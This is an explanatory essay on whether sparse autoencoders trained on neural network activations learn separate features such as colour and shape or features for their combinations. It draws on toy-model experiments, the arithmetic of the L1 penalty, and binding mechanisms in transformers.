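Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find either separate properties or combinations, depending on their size, their training objective, and how the model represents the properties. An SAE may learn a single feature for "red square" even if the model represents it by adding a direction for red to a direction for square.

Researchers have to choose the colours and shapes in advance to use probes or averaged vectors. An SAE instead learns a dictionary of directions from a model's unlabelled activations, so it could in principle reveal which features the model uses without researchers having to guess them first.

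### Why one feature can cost less than two

The standard design, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) describe in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, has two steps. Given an activation vector a, the SAE computes a list of numbers f, then uses f to rebuild a:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Researchers call each entry of f a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec with length one, and the rebuilt vector â is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. Training minimizes the average of

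‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages activity in the latents, so that only a few are active (above zero) for any one input.

Suppose a model represents a red square as r + s, where r and s are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with separate latents for red and square reconstructs this vector with both latents at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent for red squares, in the direction (r + s)/√2, reconstructs it with that latent at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined latent gives a lower penalty.

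| | Separate properties | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per object | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Latents for 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| Latents for 3 colours and 3 shapes | 6 | 9 |
| Latents for 8 colours and 8 shapes | 16 | 64 |

With two colours and two shapes, an SAE needs four latents whether it represents the properties separately or in combination. With eight of each, it needs 16 latents for the separate properties and 64 for the combinations, so only a large SAE can have a latent for every combination.

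Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that this saving could explain a pattern in Anthropic's early SAEs. An SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A larger SAE, with 16,384 latents, had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology. Anthropic suggested that the model itself has features at least this specific. On Till's account, the model may instead have separate features for "the" and for each topic, and the larger SAE has room for more combinations of them. Common combinations could also take up latents that the SAE would otherwise use for rare features, causing it to miss those features.

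### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. Composition means representing an object by combining independent features, such as red and square. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by letting the features overlap. (This is different from the "superposition catastrophe", in which adding objects together loses the pairing.) A network can use either, both or neither, which gives four codes that Olah takes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe:

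| | Each feature has its own neuron | Features overlap on the same neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Features are colour–shape pairs** | Local code | Highly distributed code |
| **Features are colours and shapes** | Semi-local code | Semi-distributed code |

Four neurons that are each either on or off have 16 possible states, so a highly distributed code can use them to represent 16 coloured shapes. But the code can represent only one coloured shape at a time, and a linear probe can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

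Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. If n features can occur in any combination, they have 2ⁿ possible states, so m on-off neurons can store at most m such features. If only a few features occur together, many of those states never occur, and the network can use the spare capacity to store other features. A semi-distributed code can therefore have both composition and superposition.

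Researchers use SAEs to undo superposition, which is a move from the right column of the table to the left. The L1 penalty can also replace separate colour and shape features with features for colour-shape pairs, which is a move from the bottom row to the top.

The codes in the two rows also allow different computations. A later neuron can use a weighted sum of the neurons in a local code to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. It can't do this with a weighted sum of separate colour and shape neurons.

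### Testing it on a tiny network

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn pairs of properties. Their inputs had four entries, which we can call red, blue, square and circle. Every input contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network learned to compress each input into two numbers and rebuild the input from them. It put red and blue at opposite ends of one axis and square and circle at opposite ends of the other, so a red square was on the diagonal between red and square.

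The researchers then trained SAEs with four latents on the two numbers. In the first experiment, an input's colour and shape always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, and only one of five trained with the same settings found any separate properties. The researchers also varied the learning rate and λ, each over a hundredfold range, and in each case only one setting produced mostly separate properties.

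When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Anders and colleagues found this surprising, because a red square with strong red and weak square no longer lies on the diagonal. In a third experiment, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. More of the SAEs found the separate properties, but many still didn't.

The network's layout is simple enough to work out what each dictionary costs. The table gives the average L1 penalty for a perfect reconstruction, leaving out λ and assuming that the varying strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

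| Inputs | Separate properties | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both at strength 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Colour and shape at independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same, but 75% of inputs have only one property | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty favours combinations in the first two experiments, though only slightly in the second. In the third it favours separate properties, so when an SAE still learned combinations there, its training had probably stopped short of the best solution. Till noted in a comment that even in the first experiment, many of the SAEs hadn't reached the optimum of their objective.

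Till proposed adding a penalty for latents whose directions are not at right angles. Anders and colleagues tried two versions, and neither helped. The four diagonals are the four property directions turned by 45 degrees, so the angles within each set are the same, and a penalty on angles is equal for both.

Larger sets of properties should make separate properties easier to find, because each pair becomes rarer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 70 known features. When two features occurred together, SAEs that were wide enough activated roughly the same latents as they did for each feature alone. The tiny network shows that SAEs can learn combinations, but the risk is probably greatest for small sets of properties and for properties that often occur together.

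### Is a combined feature a mistake?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from Apollo Research, argues that pair latents are misleading if the model's later layers read colour and shape separately. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in one layer's vectors, from features of the model, which its computations use. An SAE trained on two colours and two shapes would learn four pair latents whichever features the model uses, because activating one latent per object is sparser than activating two. Researchers could build a colour–shape structure into the SAE, but they would be assuming the answer.

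In the discussion of the Anders experiments, some readers thought the SAEs had succeeded. One said that the SAE receives only the activations, which contain no information about the directions the researchers had in mind. Another said that the activations vary most along the diagonals, so those are the natural directions to learn. Both points are reasonable defenses of the SAE, but they also support Apollo's argument. If the same activations fit both descriptions, only what later layers do with them can show which description matches the model.

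Another objection is that pairs may be good enough. If we know how "red square" and "red circle" each affect later layers, we can work out the effect of red. Apollo's researchers replied in the comments that the same is true of individual neurons, which already contain all the information, and that the whole purpose of a dictionary is to find the right parts. The objection seems right if we only want to know whether a model has detected a red square, but a list of pairs doesn't show whether different objects share a feature for red.

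Another reader noted that one could detect the colour–shape structure in the activations without looking at later layers. The researchers agreed, but answered that a structure can be present without the model using it. They also accepted that their argument isn't conclusive. Some newer methods learn from more than one layer. For example, transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers. Apollo's researchers conceded that the basic versions of these methods have similar problems.

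They also noted that SAEs don't always favour pairs. If three colours and three shapes are active in the same vector, nine pair latents would be active but only six separate ones. This matters for binding because a vector that represents several objects can contain several colours and shapes. If the vector simply adds together the properties of a red square and a blue circle, it contains both red and circle, so a "red circle" latent can be active even though there is no red circle. An active pair latent is therefore not proof that the model has bound the pair.

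### Dictionaries from real language models

Bolik and colleagues used phrases such as "yellow shovel" to test how real SAEs handle properties. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if an SAE has separate latents for objects and properties, adding "yellow" should leave the latents for "shovel" active. They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. They found similar trends in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

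One possible cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues (2024) identified in *A Is for Absorption*. A latent that seems to detect a general property, such as a word's first letter, may fail to activate for some words that have it because a more specific latent activates instead. In the shovel example, a "yellow shovel" latent could activate in place of the "shovel" latent. But Bolik and colleagues found much the same losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

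The lost latents also don't show that the SAEs learned combinations. When an adjective replaces "a" as the word before the noun, a latent that tracks the preceding word should switch off. In the smallest model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, so some of the information may have been present at that position earlier and then left it.

Makelov and colleagues had a better standard for comparison, because they first found separate features that worked. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two came first. They made a vector for each value of these attributes by averaging activations, much as Savietto and colleagues did for colours.

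Adding up three of these vectors approximated the activations well. To change an attribute, the researchers replaced one vector with another. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer as when they patched in activations from a sentence with the new value. SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence did less well, even when the researchers changed up to six latents. With SAEs trained on ordinary text, they often had to change 32 or more to get a clear effect. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs could split an attribute with only two values into many latents with no clear meaning. So a model can have separate, usable directions for its properties even when an SAE doesn't give each one its own latent.

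*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE mixes features when it allows too few or too many active latents, and that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves some latents for relations labelled by researchers, and *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the structure of the concepts in advance. Labels can make a dictionary easier to use, but a dictionary with a built-in latent for red can't show whether the model itself represents red separately from other properties.

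### Echoes and tags

Binding gives an SAE further ways to produce a confusing dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a model that stores two objects in one vector as

x + Ay,

where x contains the first object's features, y contains the second's, and A is a matrix that keeps them apart. If red has the direction v in the first object, it has the direction Av in the second. When A is a random matrix, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so an SAE is likely to learn a latent for each. With m properties, it would learn 2m latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra ones echo features.

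The same matrix A would turn every first-object property into its second-object version, so the model would be applying one rule to all of them. A researcher who found two unrelated directions for red might miss this rule and conclude that the model doesn't share red across objects. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that relates many pairs of latents. Binding by multiplication would be harder to handle, because it could produce m² features, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn.

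Echoes also complicate steering. Suppose each word's vector contains that word's features plus an echo, which is a transformed copy of the previous word's features. A probe for toxic language might detect the echo, while the model's next word depends mostly on the original features. Removing the probe's direction would then have little effect on the next word, even though the probe was accurate.

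Tags such as binding IDs cause a different problem because they have no meaning of their own. A model only has to check whether two tags match, so their values could be effectively random from one text to the next, and an SAE might find nothing to interpret. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hard-to-find information "dark matter". The tags in language models seem more regular. They mostly follow the order of the pairs, so an SAE could in principle learn latents for "first pair" and "second pair".

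A model may also use the same directions for both items and represent their order by how strongly it weights each one. *Order by Scale* (2025) found this in a small transformer trained to copy two items in order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trained SAEs on that network. One latent's value correlated at 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling this latent swapped the order in 49.8% of all outputs. Listing only which latents were active would not have revealed this, because the information was in the latent's value.

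### A circuit with addresses and payloads

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) compares an SAE with a binding mechanism that researchers had fully worked out. The researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers on artificial facts, each made of an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Alice lives-in Paris". According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's account of what appears to be the same work, each prompt had five to eight comma-separated facts and a question such as "lives-in Alice ?". The question put the relation before the entity so that the network couldn't just continue a repeated sequence. After 16 million training examples, the network answered every test question correctly.

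The network works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one attention head writes an address at the comma after each fact, made from the entity and the relation. The other head writes the payload, which is the value, at the same comma.
2. In the second layer, the question mark attends to the comma whose address matches the question, and the network outputs that comma's payload.

Linear probes read the entity, the relation and the pair of them from the first head's output with 100% accuracy. They read the value with 100% accuracy from the second head, but not at all from the first. To find out how the address represents a pair, the researchers averaged it for each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs and compared the averages with a sum:

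address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation)

Here μ is a constant. The sum explained 99.8% of the variation among the pairs, so the address has almost no interaction term. The network can still distinguish the facts because each address stays at its own comma. A fact with the right entity but the wrong relation matches the question only partly. In every test prompt, both second-layer heads matched the right comma much more strongly than any other.

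The researchers also checked that the network uses the addresses. When they copied the right fact's address to the comma of a wrong fact, the network no longer clearly favoured either fact's value. When they also corrupted the original address, the network switched to the wrong fact's value, which went from scoring 24.5 below the right value to scoring 24.5 above it.

They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. One SAE used the output of the address head, and the other used the residual stream after the first layer, which contains both address and payload. For each entity, relation, value or pair, they found the latent that detected it best and calculated its F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

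| What the latent should detect | Activations | Linear probe | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| Entity–relation pair | Residual stream | 100% | 0.195 |
| Value | Residual stream | 100% | 0.958 |

Both SAEs rebuilt more than 99% of the variation in the activations, and the network still answered every question correctly using the rebuilt activations. An SAE can therefore preserve the information used to answer the questions without giving each part its own latent.

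The network builds the address by adding an entity part to a relation part, so a good dictionary would have latents for entities and relations and none for pairs. We should therefore expect a low score for pairs, although the paper presents the missing pair latents as the SAE's main failure. For example, if the 1,000 pairs came from 100 entities and ten relations, a latent that detected one entity perfectly would be right about a particular pair only one time in ten. Its F1 score for that pair would be about 0.18, close to the 0.195 in the table.

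The scores for entities and relations are stronger evidence of a problem, since separate latents for them should have scored close to 1. The cause may be the number of active latents. These SAEs had no L1 penalty and a fixed average of eight active latents, but the address requires only two. Merging an entity and a relation into one latent would therefore have brought little benefit, while the extra active latents made it possible to split each into several. That would fit the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that too many active latents also lead to mixed features.

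### What a "red" latent can tell us

The presence or absence of a red latent in an SAE doesn't establish whether the model shares its code for red across objects. The model may use one direction for red while the SAE has only "red square" and "red circle" latents, or several latents for red. Conversely, if the model has unrelated directions for red squares and red circles, a small SAE may save a latent by learning their average, which would look like a shared "red".

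Linear probes avoid some of these problems but can also fail. In tests with artificial features in heavy superposition, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that probes performed badly even when their training labels were perfect. A standard method for finding sparse codes recovered the features well when given the true directions, but not when given the directions an SAE had learned. The SAE's learned directions were therefore a problem, as well as any problem in how it computes its latents.

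A dictionary of pairs can still provide evidence about sharing if researchers compare its directions. Till suggested checking whether the direction for a combination is close to the sum of the directions for its parts. This also works without a latent for red. If d is the direction of each pair latent multiplied by the latent's typical value, one can calculate

d(red square) − d(blue square) − d(red circle) + d(blue circle).

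If the result is close to zero, colour and shape hardly interact, and the SAE has combined properties that are separate in the activations. We multiply by the typical value because SAE directions all have length one, which hides differences in how far each object's activations move. Steering a blue circle with the colour change measured on squares would then show whether the model uses the shared part.
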